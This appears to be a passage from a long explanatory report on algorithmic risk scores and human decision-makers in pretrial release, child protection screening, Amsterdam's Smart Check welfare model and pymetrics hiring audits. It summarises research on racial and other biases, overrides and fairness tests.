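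In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones were less likely to weigh demographic facts such as race, and more likely to consider mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford to pay. The sample is small, but the answers match the court records. Experience, sex, political party and a law degree did not predict who was better. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

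### Scores trained on judges' decisions

Selective labels also affect how scores are built, because models are usually trained on misconduct data only from people whom judges released. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull developed a method for measuring discrimination despite the missing outcomes. They ask whether white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released have the same chance of release.

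In this invented example, a court releases 80 of 100 white defendants, 6 of whom commit misconduct, and 70 of 100 Black defendants, 10 of whom do. If the court had released everyone, 10 of the white defendants and 20 of the Black defendants would have committed misconduct.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 80 of 100 (80%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Released, among people who would behave well | 74 of 90 (82%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
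| Released, among people who would not | 6 of 10 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |

The overall gap is 10 points. Among the people who would have behaved well, it is 7 points, and differences in risk can't explain that gap. The court knows how many released people behaved well or badly, but not how many of the jailed people would have. To work out those numbers, it needs only the misconduct rate that each group would have had if everyone had been released. The researchers estimate this rate by comparing misconduct under strict and lenient judges and extending the pattern to a judge who releases everyone. Angelova and colleagues later adapted this approach. In New York City, Arnold and colleagues attributed two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to unequal treatment of people with the same potential for misconduct.

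The same method works for an algorithm, with its recommendations in place of the judges' decisions. This also requires estimating each group's misconduct rate among everyone the algorithm would release. When the three economists tested a machine-learning model trained on New York cases without data on race, it recommended releasing white defendants about 8 points more often than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

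A criminal record can act as a proxy for race. If police arrest Black residents more readily, a Black defendant may have a longer record than a white defendant who is just as likely to return to court. The researchers estimate these differences among people who would have the same outcome if released, remove them from the inputs, and build the score from what remains. In their New York data, this removed the measured discrimination. It also made predictions more accurate, because the method corrected for the missing outcomes.

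Both the test and the repair assume that recorded misconduct is accurate. If the records include new arrests, unequal policing can cause label bias. The method would then miss part of the discrimination, and better statistical analysis of the same arrest records would not reveal it. Missed court dates are less affected by this problem, though people also miss court for other reasons, such as lack of transport.

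### Repairing the score, the judge or the override

In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, a more accurate score would have helped less than better use of the existing one. A modern machine-learning model reduced estimated misconduct by another 0.4 points at the same release rates, while judges' overrides raised it by 2.4 points. Repairing a score can still be worthwhile, particularly if the score treats equally risky people differently, but a judge who overrides one recommendation in five can undo much of the benefit.

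Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to ignore race, to consider what a defendant can afford before setting money bail, and to learn from regular feedback about people they released. Their evidence shows what better judges do, but it doesn't show that weaker judges would improve by copying them. The trials with hiring managers are also a reason to be cautious about training. Feedback would be lopsided too, because it wouldn't show a judge which people she had wrongly jailed.

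Ending overrides would reduce misconduct on average, but it would also stop the judges who improve on the score from doing so. Judges' performance was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.64 between the first and second halves of their cases after allowing for chance, but the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify reliably who should keep the power to override. A court could more easily restrict the grounds for an override, for instance by not accepting a missing telephone number as a reason for detention.

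Kentucky judges often rejected recommendations that would have treated Black and white defendants more equally. After the law, Black defendants were 9.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to receive a lenient decision. Albright calculates that the gap would have been 3.3 points if every judge had followed the recommendation. A stricter override rule could have removed most of the disparity, but not the remaining 3.3 points, which came from Black defendants' higher average risk scores.

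## Child protection: social workers with a risk score

American child protection agencies receive about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect a year, and their staff often have only minutes to decide which families to investigate. If they miss a child in danger, the child may die, but a needless investigation can be traumatic for a family. Black children are 88% more likely than white children to face an investigation by the age of 18 (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*). Some agencies now give staff a risk score when they decide whether to investigate.

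### From a phone call to an investigation

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, a case begins when a teacher, doctor, relative or neighbour reports a concern. State law requires reports of abuse to go straight to an investigator. The other reports, about 85% of the total, mainly allege neglect. For these, a call screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor approves or rejects the recommendation. In an investigation, the investigator visits the home, talks to people who know the family, and has 60 days to reach a conclusion. The agency may offer or require services, and a court can order the child's removal to foster care.

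Screeners could always look up a family in a county database of earlier reports, foster care placements, arrests and other public records, but they had little guidance on how to use it. They also rarely found out what happened to a family afterwards, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which turns these records into a score from 1 to 20 for each child in the home. Race is not an input. The screener sees only the highest score in the household, and investigators never see it. For most families, the score is only advice. If the score is above 17 and a child is 16 or younger, the screen shows a high-risk notice in place of the number. Investigation is then the default, and only a supervisor can override it. A low-risk notice, added in 2018, recommends against investigating some families with low scores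 and no young children.

### A label that the agency helps to create

The score estimates how likely a court is to remove the child from home within two years if the agency investigates. Removal is a stand-in for maltreatment, which no database fully records. The tool's first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again if the agency did not investigate, and showed the higher of the two scores.

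But a removal also reflects what caseworkers and courts chose to do. If they removed Black children more readily than white children in equal danger, a model trained on those removals would have label bias. It can learn to rate Black children as riskier through records that differ by race. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research in Michigan in which reports about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than reports about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment.

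Critics also object to the data the tool uses. A family that relies on public clinics leaves records in the county's database, while a family that pays for a private therapist does not. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), nine of the 13 county workers interviewed said that the tool overestimated the risk for families with many such records. The county replied that receiving benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families, and the second version of the tool stopped using benefits as an input. Poorer families may still score higher because of other public records.

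The best evidence that such a score measures real danger comes from a Colorado county that uses a tool closely related to Allegheny's. The economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills studied the Colorado tool in *Better Together* (2025), which has the same title as the paper on hiring interviews. Children with higher scores later had more hospital visits for injuries and other possible signs of maltreatment, and this held across the main racial, ethnic and income groups. Hospitals keep these records independently of the child protection agency. But this pattern does not show that the same score means the same level of danger in every group.

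### What Allegheny's workers did with the score

Until December 2017, a technical fault made the Allegheny tool show some screeners the wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used this fault in a 2020 study, which Rittenhouse and colleagues summarise. Screeners' decisions moved closer to the scores after the tool was introduced, but screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit that information.

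This is encouraging, but it was a mild test of automation bias. The fault affected only a small fraction of reports, and the wrong score was usually close to the right one. According to Cheng and colleagues, supervisors were also willing to reject the tool's strongest advice, and declined to investigate 21% of the children for whom investigation was the default.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more and nobody else. The table shows the share of children investigated, excluding reports where the law or agency rules determined the decision.

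| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool (January 2015 to July 2016) | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Workers with the tool (August 2016 to May 2018) | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
| Score alone (August 2016 to May 2018) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |

Workers with the tool therefore had less than half the racial gap that the score alone would have produced. The cut-off of 15 makes the score look worse than most other cut-offs would. The researchers chose it because the tool labelled scores of 15 and above as high risk, and because the policy would have investigated about 62% of children, close to the actual 58%. The workers' gap was smaller than the score's at every cut-off from 10 to 20.

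To find out why, the researchers watched and interviewed workers in July 2021. In one case the tool gave a family the maximum score of 20. The family had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times, but the child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no use in an investigation. In another, the tool recommended against investigating a mother who had allegedly withheld her daughter's psychiatric medicine, but the caseworker planned to investigate anyway. Five caseworkers said they considered a family's race because they thought people reported Black families too readily.

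These explanations are plausible, but the workers gave them three to five years after the decisions in the table, when the county was using a newer version of the tool. The score was also better than the workers at predicting the outcomes it was trained on. That comparison is hard to interpret, because investigating a family can make a child's removal more likely, and workers said they were also judging the child's immediate safety.

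### The racial gap before and after the tool

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied a longer period, using 79,725 reports from January 2010 to September 2019 in which screeners could decide whether to investigate. Before the county introduced the tool, it investigated reports involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports involving only white children. The gap shrank by 3.3 points after the tool's introduction. Some of the original gap reflected differences in the children's ages, the allegations and the risk scores, which the researchers could calculate for reports from 2013 onwards. After they adjusted for these differences, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and about half that afterwards.

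The gap narrowed most among reports with scores from 18 to 20, falling by 6 points from 9.2. In most of these cases the tool made investigation the default. In Kentucky, a uniform recommendation had widened a racial gap because judges followed it unevenly. Allegheny's screeners had less freedom to do that because they needed a supervisor's approval to reject the default. Screeners also differed less from one another, and those with the largest racial gaps moved closer to the rest.

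The county gave the tool to all its screeners at once, so another change in 2016 could explain part of the result. That is less likely because the change would have to have affected high-scoring reports most. For removals, the researchers used the abuse reports that the county always investigated as a comparison group. Relative to that group, the racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, or about half, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 3.5 points.

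Because a smaller gap does not by itself mean better decisions, the researchers counted two kinds of apparent mistake, each as a share of all reports.

| | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No investigation, but a child removed within six months | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Investigation that confirmed no allegation | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

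Both kinds of error became less common in both groups. Missed cases fell by a larger proportion for white children, which suggests the tool drew attention to white families in serious trouble whom screeners had been overlooking. Families may disagree about whether this is fairer, since part of the gap may have closed because more white families faced an investigation.

The measures also depend on the agency's own findings, but a removal may be a mistake, and an investigation that confirms nothing may still lead to useful help. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that the trend is still informative because the tool probably did not change how often removals were mistaken. Even by their estimates, screeners remained 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than white children in equal danger, down from 9 or 10.

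Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, two of the three authors, built the tool under contract to the county. They disclose this, their continuing work for the county, and their interests in a data consulting company. An outside evaluation commissioned by the county and published in 2019 also found a smaller racial gap in investigations, but found that accuracy improved mainly for white children and that the racial gap in accuracy may have widened. The evidence that the racial gap in investigations shrank is therefore stronger than the evidence that decisions improved equally for both groups.

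### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills could separate the effect of a score from other changes because a large Colorado county randomly chose the families whose scores its workers could see. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Each weekday morning, teams of about six workers read out new reports, looked up the families and agreed on what to do. For families in the group with the tool, the team could also check the scores. Families stayed in the same group if someone reported them again.

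The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted removal within two years, mostly from the household's past contact with child protection. It did not use the new report. A score of 1 meant a chance of removal below 0.5%, 15 meant 14%, and 20 meant 48%. There was no default, and teams were free to ignore the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

Grimon and Mills used hospital records for the 3,431 children reported in the trial's first year. Children whose cases were assessed with the tool later had an average of 0.15 hospital visits for injuries, compared with 0.21 for those assessed without it, a reduction of 29%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 51%, so the benefit could be small or very large. The researchers had not planned in advance to use only children reported in the first year, but their main results also held for the full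 sample. Visits with a diagnosis of maltreatment were rare and did not clearly change, so the trial is better evidence that the tool reduced injuries than that it reduced abuse.

Teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the tool, but they chose different families. Investigators found injuries on 6% of the children they visited when the team had no score and on about 11% when it had one. Children the teams did not investigate also came to less harm when the team had the score, which suggests that teams were better at recognising who was safe. Yet the teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often.

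Teams without the score investigated Black children with below-median scores 60 percentage points more often than other children with similar scores, while teams with the score investigated both groups at about the same rate. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, and the smallest group in this comparison may have had as few as 23. In a group that small, chance alone can easily shift a rate by 20 points. The gap shrank however the researchers classified race, but its size is very uncertain. They saw no clear increase in harm to the low-scoring Black children, though the numbers were too small to rule one out.

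### Families the score alone would have investigated

Using the score alone would have created a disparity for Hispanic and low-income children that the teams' decisions did not have. Grimon and Mills found that if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, it would have investigated significantly more Hispanic children, and more children in families receiving food stamps, than the teams did without the tool.

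Teams with the tool avoided this mainly by not treating the score as a ranking. Their investigation rate rose only modestly with the score, because the caller's current concern often mattered more. A family with a long history may have a high score, but state law bars an investigation if the new allegation would not count as abuse or neglect. The trial does not show which facts led teams not to investigate particular Hispanic or low-income families.

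Sorting children by score is enough to show whom the rule would investigate, but it is much harder to tell whether the rule would have made those children safer. To examine this, Grimon and Mills divided the children in the group without the tool as follows.

| | Score alone would investigate | Score alone would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | Outcome known | Outcome unknown; assume the child would have been no worse off without an investigation |
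| Team did not investigate | Outcome unknown; try a range of possible benefits from an investigation | Outcome known |

The assumption in the top right cell favours the score, because some of those children may have needed the investigation. Even under this assumption, children did slightly better when teams had the score than they would have with the score alone, provided that an investigation reduces harm by less than one standard deviation. That limit seems realistic, since even children placed in foster care differed from the rest by less than half a standard deviation.

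The difference was small enough to be due to chance. According to the paper's abstract, the comparison confirms complementarity, but that is too strong a claim about children's safety. The score alone may have protected children just as well, though there is no sign that it would have protected them better. The evidence for human judgement is stronger on who gets investigated, though some of those estimates are imprecise too.

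### More attention for the new allegation

It is odd that a score should improve decisions that did not follow it. Grimon and Mills suggest that it saved teams the effort of piecing together a family's history, so that they could concentrate on the new allegation and read it in the light of that history. They describe the team's judgement with a simple model:

estimated risk = (1 − γ) × average risk the team expects + γ × risk suggested by the case

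Here γ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how reliable the team's reading of the case is. Suppose a Black child and a white child have identical files that suggest a risk of 20 out of 100, but the team expects an average risk of 60 for Black children and 40 for white children. If γ is 0.5, the team rates the Black child at 40 and the white child at 30. If the score makes the file easier to interpret and γ rises to 0.8, the ratings fall to 28 and 24. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 4, although the team's beliefs about the two groups have not changed.

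The teams' notes offer some support. With the tool, teams were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words about time or urgency, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes or discussed the case for at least 15 minutes.

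Grimon and Mills call this evidence suggestive. They did not know before the trial that they would get the notes, and they chose these groups of words after more open-ended searches found no pattern. The total length of discussions did not clearly change. Seeing any score on the screen may also have reminded teams to think about family history.

Transcripts of caseworkers' discussions also suggest that risk scores have limited influence. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found that workers ignored mid-range scores and paid attention only to very high or very low ones. They did not object to algorithms on principle, but when they disagreed with a score, they said it relied too much on the past and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision to match it.

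### Whether the effects last

A score that teams are free to ignore may influence them less over time. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied a similar tool in a large county in the western United States, using about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023. Because of a technical limitation, teams could see the score in morning screening meetings but not in afternoon ones. The paper concludes that the score made teams slightly less likely to investigate low-risk families and more likely to choose a less intrusive form of assessment for some of the others. It did not increase investigations of high-risk families, which agrees with the Colorado trial.

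These effects faded, even though teams consulted the tool more over time. Grimon and Mills saw no decline during their 17-month trial. Their trial is the more reliable study, because the morning and afternoon teams that Haim and Vaithianathan compared differed in other ways. After the tool arrived, morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average scores were about the same. Because timestamps were unreliable, Haim and Vaithianathan also could not tell morning meetings from afternoon ones before the tool arrived. Their article contradicts itself, since one passage attributes the overall effect to more investigations of low-risk families. It does not estimate racial gaps or test whether teams paid more attention to the new allegation.

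Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could investigate high-scoring reports by default and require teams to explain any override. Allegheny's experience offers some support for this. The overall racial gap in investigations there fell sharply when the county introduced the tool and then partly returned, but the reduction lasted among the highest-scoring reports, where the default usually applied.

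The Colorado results suggest that a default would have added little there. Without the tool, children with a score of 20 whom teams did not investigate later came to much more harm than average. When teams could see the score, most of that excess disappeared, although they investigated no more of these children than before. Requiring an investigation of every child with a score of 20 would have increased total investigations by a fifth. A default may therefore help more where screeners use a score unevenly than where teams already discuss each case together.

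Allegheny has revised its tool several times. The third version, from 2019, was still the latest when Rittenhouse and colleagues wrote their 2026 article, but it is unclear how the county's screeners use it in late 2026. Oregon has stopped using a similar tool, and California dropped plans for one, partly because of concerns about racial equity. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that such concerns should not automatically rule out a tool, but they warn other agencies not to expect the same results without doing their own evaluation.

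## Amsterdam: a welfare model corrected before use

Amsterdam's welfare office tested its model, Smart Check, before it affected any applicant, whereas Allegheny County learned how its score affected Black and white families only after staff had started using it. The Amsterdam tests showed a bias against migrants, which the city corrected. When the model screened real applications in 2023, its errors affected other groups more, and the city abandoned the model.

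The city had reason to be careful. In a national scandal over childcare benefits, Dutch authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the government resigned in 2021. Amsterdam itself had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated an applicant's education, neighbourhood, gender and parenthood as risk factors, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

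### How Smart Check selected applications

Amsterdam's caseworkers check each welfare application for irregularities and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to replace the caseworkers in choosing whom to investigate, so that fewer people would be investigated and a larger share of investigations would find wrongdoing.

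The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up separate contributions from its inputs so that staff can see what raised a score. It had 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Smart Check flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

People still made the decisions. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's official entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved an investigation, another investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too much. Caseworkers handled the unflagged applications and could still refer any of them for investigation.

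Smart Check was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports found that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The training data therefore came mostly from people who had already aroused suspicion. The city also admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

### The first test

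In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The table shows the first model's results by citizenship. The last row follows from the others.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
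| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Labelled worth investigating | 47% | 60% |

The model flagged non-Dutch applicants much more often, but those flags were more likely to be right than its flags of Dutch applicants. A city that judged the model only by its false discovery rate could have concluded that it was biased against Dutch citizens.

Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on efficiency. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a guide for its own developers, adds the practical advantage that an office can calculate the false positive share without knowing how many errors the unflagged applications contain.

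But this choice made the bias look smaller. By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. Among applicants whose files did not deserve an investigation, they were 70% more likely. The gap was also larger between other groups. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

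The last row of the table should have been a warning. If caseworkers flagged 7% of beneficiaries but about half of the test cases deserved investigation, then either the test cases were not typical applications or they were judged by a much lower standard. Either way, good test results were weak evidence of how the model would perform in daily use.

### The same test for caseworkers

The city also measured whom its caseworkers wrongly flagged, which institutions rarely do before introducing a model. Caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants. The model wrongly flagged men and non-Dutch applicants more often, and Lighthouse Reports judged it more biased against vulnerable groups overall than the caseworkers were.

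The model was trained on the office's own records but had the opposite bias from the caseworkers. One possible explanation, which nobody appears to have tested, is that caseworkers sent Dutch applicants to the investigators on weaker grounds, so investigators would have found fewer errors in the Dutch cases. A model trained on those results would underrate the risk of Dutch applicants and, by comparison, overrate everyone else's.

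### Reweighting the training data

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Kamiran and Calders, in *Data preprocessing techniques*, give the standard version of this method, which the city's handbook also describes:

weight = (cases in the group × cases with the label) / (all cases × cases in the group with that label)

In this invented example, an office has 1,000 past cases, 500 from each nationality group. Half of the cases deserved an investigation, so if nationality made no difference, each row of the table would contain 250 cases.

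| | Actual cases | Expected cases | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |

The office then retrains the model, counting each case in the top row as 1.25 cases, each case in the second row as 0.83, and so on. With these weights, half of each group's cases count as worth investigating. This makes the model less likely to treat facts that are common among non-Western applicants as signs of error. The office uses nationality only to set the weights, and the model does not receive it when scoring a new application.

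Amsterdam weighted its cases in the same directions. This makes sense if the original difference came from biased selection or biased labels. If one group really did make more errors, the weights would train the model on a false pattern. The weights also equalise the labels in the training data rather than the false positive share, which was the city's concern, so only testing could show whether they had worked.

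In tests of the corrected model, the false positive share was almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. The city wrote in its register entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic.

Other gaps remained or grew. The city had corrected only for nationality, and men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting increased the difference. The city did not notice because its bias analysis did not include whether applicants had children.

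Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. An office can check a few such combinations, but the groups soon become too small for it to measure bias.

### The live pilot

Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications in a pilot that ran from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports, though according to the city's pages it started in April. The table shows which group was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

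| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in tests | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also failed to reduce the number of investigations, which increased instead. The share that found something was about the same as under the caseworkers.

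The City of Amsterdam gives a more favourable account on its project page. It reports that in the final evaluation the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The claim about false positives is hard to reconcile with Lighthouse Reports' findings. If investigations became more common and were no more likely to find anything, the number of needless ones must have risen. The page has no figures to explain the difference.

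Lighthouse Reports' figures have limits too. Its *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the journalists' code on the real data and returned totals. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test cases, and some results after reweighting differed slightly from those in its own bias report.

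In the pilot, the model's errors fell on the same groups as the caseworkers' errors had. Nobody knows whether the model treated those groups better or worse than caseworkers would have, because it had replaced them in selecting applications. A person also reviewed each application, according to the Pulitzer Center's article, but that person was checking the model's flags rather than choosing independently. The earlier figures for caseworkers came from different applicants, so they don't allow a direct comparison. The city could have kept one by leaving a random half of the applications to caseworkers, much as the Colorado trial randomly withheld its risk score.

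### Why the errors moved

The rise in investigations is the easier result to explain. Lighthouse Reports argues that the threshold was too low, because cases worth investigating were much more common in the training data than among real applicants. A standard correction shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of the training cases deserved investigation but only 7% of new applications do:

real odds = odds implied by the score × (0.07 / 0.93) / (0.5 / 0.5)

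A score of 0.56 implies odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27. Multiplying by 0.075 gives real odds of about 0.096, or a 9% chance. To flag only applications with a real chance of at least 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. This calculation assumes that good applications looked the same in both sets of data, and that bad ones did too, which is doubtful. Also, 7% is only the share that caseworkers flagged. Still, the city could have tried a higher threshold without retraining the model.

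The reweighting may have caused the new bias against Dutch applicants, so a higher threshold would not necessarily have removed it. The new weights raised the scores of people whose files resembled those of Western applicants, which cancelled out a gap in the test data. If the gap was smaller among ordinary applicants, the same adjustment would have overcorrected. The applicants may also have changed after the test applications, which dated from 2021 and early 2022. The City of Amsterdam warns about such changes in its handbook and gives the pandemic as an example.

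Chance could account for part of the result, particularly for women. Suppose the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same relative gap would be hard to attribute to chance. The city was therefore reasonable to call a pilot of this size "inconclusive", but the results are equally inconclusive as evidence that the model was fair.

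For applicants, the repair of Smart Check failed because equal treatment in the tests did not carry over into use. The threshold and the unrepresentative training data explain some of the failure, and the city could have fixed these problems. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to do so. But his team could not say "definitely" that the model was not discriminating, and further testing would have exposed more people to needless investigations.

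In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city council agreed the following April. The safeguards had worked in one respect, because the city set out what it would measure, found that the model did not meet its aims, and withdrew it within months. Amazon took longer to give up its recruiting tool, and Optum's care score was already widely used when outside researchers found its bias. Amsterdam's cautious approach cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte.

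Some critics thought the city should never have reached that stage. In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and their representatives called for an end to the project, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. De Zwart asked why the city did not build a model to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. A wrong flag from such a model would do much less harm.

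### Back to the caseworkers

When the pilot ended, caseworkers again chose whom to investigate, although the city's own comparison had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. In the article on the Pulitzer Center's website, Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, described stopping as "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, said that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically.

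The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times, and it is unclear whether the city has published it since. Other changes in the department are only loosely related to the problem. A draft city policy proposed to distinguish more sharply between deliberate abuse and honest mistakes, which may make investigations less damaging but does not change who is investigated. The City of Amsterdam's *Annotatie voor wethouder van Buren* (2024), a memo on an inquiry into racism in the welfare department, reports signs of discrimination there. The inquiry could not substantiate the accusations against 13 named employees, and it examined staff conduct, not the selection of applications.

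Amsterdam held the model to a standard it did not apply to its caseworkers. This is partly defensible, since a city should be surer of a new system than of one it already has, and a model can repeat an error on every application. But the standard, "not discriminating", was also poorly defined. The city's handbook says there is no widely accepted way to decide how large a gap is too large. TU Eindhoven's *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) adds that lawyers and data scientists are often still unsure how far statistical measures match the legal test for discrimination.

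The city can keep checking its caseworkers' decisions without a model. It has already counted their wrong flags by group, and it could repeat the count every year. It could also investigate a small random sample of the applications they pass to see which errors they miss. Correcting any problems it found would be harder, because the city cannot reweight caseworkers' experience as it can a model's training data, and it has not reported trying new selection rules or feedback for them.

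## Hiring software that passed its bias audits

Amsterdam withdrew its welfare model after a pilot of a few months. pymetrics, an American company that sells hiring software, also tested its models for bias before using them, and the models screened millions of job applicants between 2018 and 2022. Like Mullainathan, pymetrics (2023) argued that biased software has an advantage over biased people, because "at least the AI can be corrected". The company passed two outside audits. Researchers later examined four years of its records and found that about one position in ten failed the bias test that the company had designed its models to pass.

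### Choosing a model that passes

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes how pymetrics built a hiring model from 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism. The company had 50 to 100 of an employer's high-performing staff play the games, then trained a model to distinguish them from a comparison group in its database. The model therefore identifies applicants who play like people the employer already rates highly, and that similarity is only a stand-in for doing the job well. The model does not receive an applicant's race or sex.

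The company's standard of fairness was the four-fifths rule, which comes from US federal guidelines of 1978. It compares how often an employer selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

A ratio below 0.8 between two groups' selection rates generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If a model recommends 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75 and the model fails. Recommending 50% of Black applicants would raise the ratio to 0.83, and the model would pass despite a gap of 10 percentage points.

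Before releasing a model, pymetrics ran it on a test group, typically more than 10,000 earlier players who had reported their race and sex, with each demographic group equally represented. Its software searched for the combination of game measurements that predicted well with the smallest gaps between groups. The final model had to pass both when it recommended the top half of players and when it recommended the top 30%. If no model passed, pymetrics could either ask the employer to reconsider which staff to use as examples or release nothing.

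### The 2021 audit

Wilson and his team at Northeastern University examined this process in the summer of 2020 and published their findings in 2021. They had the company's source code and the working files from seven completed projects, including the full data for one. They checked whether the code calculated the four-fifths rule correctly and whether any model used race or sex as an input. They also fed the software manipulated data about an employer's staff to try to get a biased model through. Every route through the code led to the fairness test, so the software either corrected a biased model or blocked it.

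A careless or dishonest employee could still have uploaded an untested model. To prevent this, pymetrics made its data scientists complete a checklist of more than 100 questions, which a second data scientist reviewed. The auditors considered this a reasonable safeguard. They also found that some groups skipped more games than others, but filling in the missing results by different methods did not change whether the model passed.

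The auditors concluded that pymetrics "passed the audit", within stated limits. They had agreed not to question the company's choice of the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of race and gender, such as Black women. They also did not investigate whether the games predict job performance. pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university before seeing the results. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the paper, but the auditors kept control of the methods and findings.

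*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) still presented the case as an example of accountable AI done well. The praise is fair for the testing procedure, but a model that treats the test group equally may not treat the applicants for a particular job equally. The auditors could not directly check whether the test group resembled real applicants. They relied on the company's promise to retest models in use and replace any that failed, and their audit did not cover that retesting.

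### Counting one position at a time

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained pymetrics' records from December 2018 to December 2022, covering 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The models recommended about 58% of applications, and the researchers believe employers rarely considered the rest.

With all positions pooled, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The company's researchers had also pooled their data and found no adverse impact. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues tested the positions separately. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was too large to attribute to chance, after correcting for the hundreds of tests they ran.

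| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 47 of 883 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
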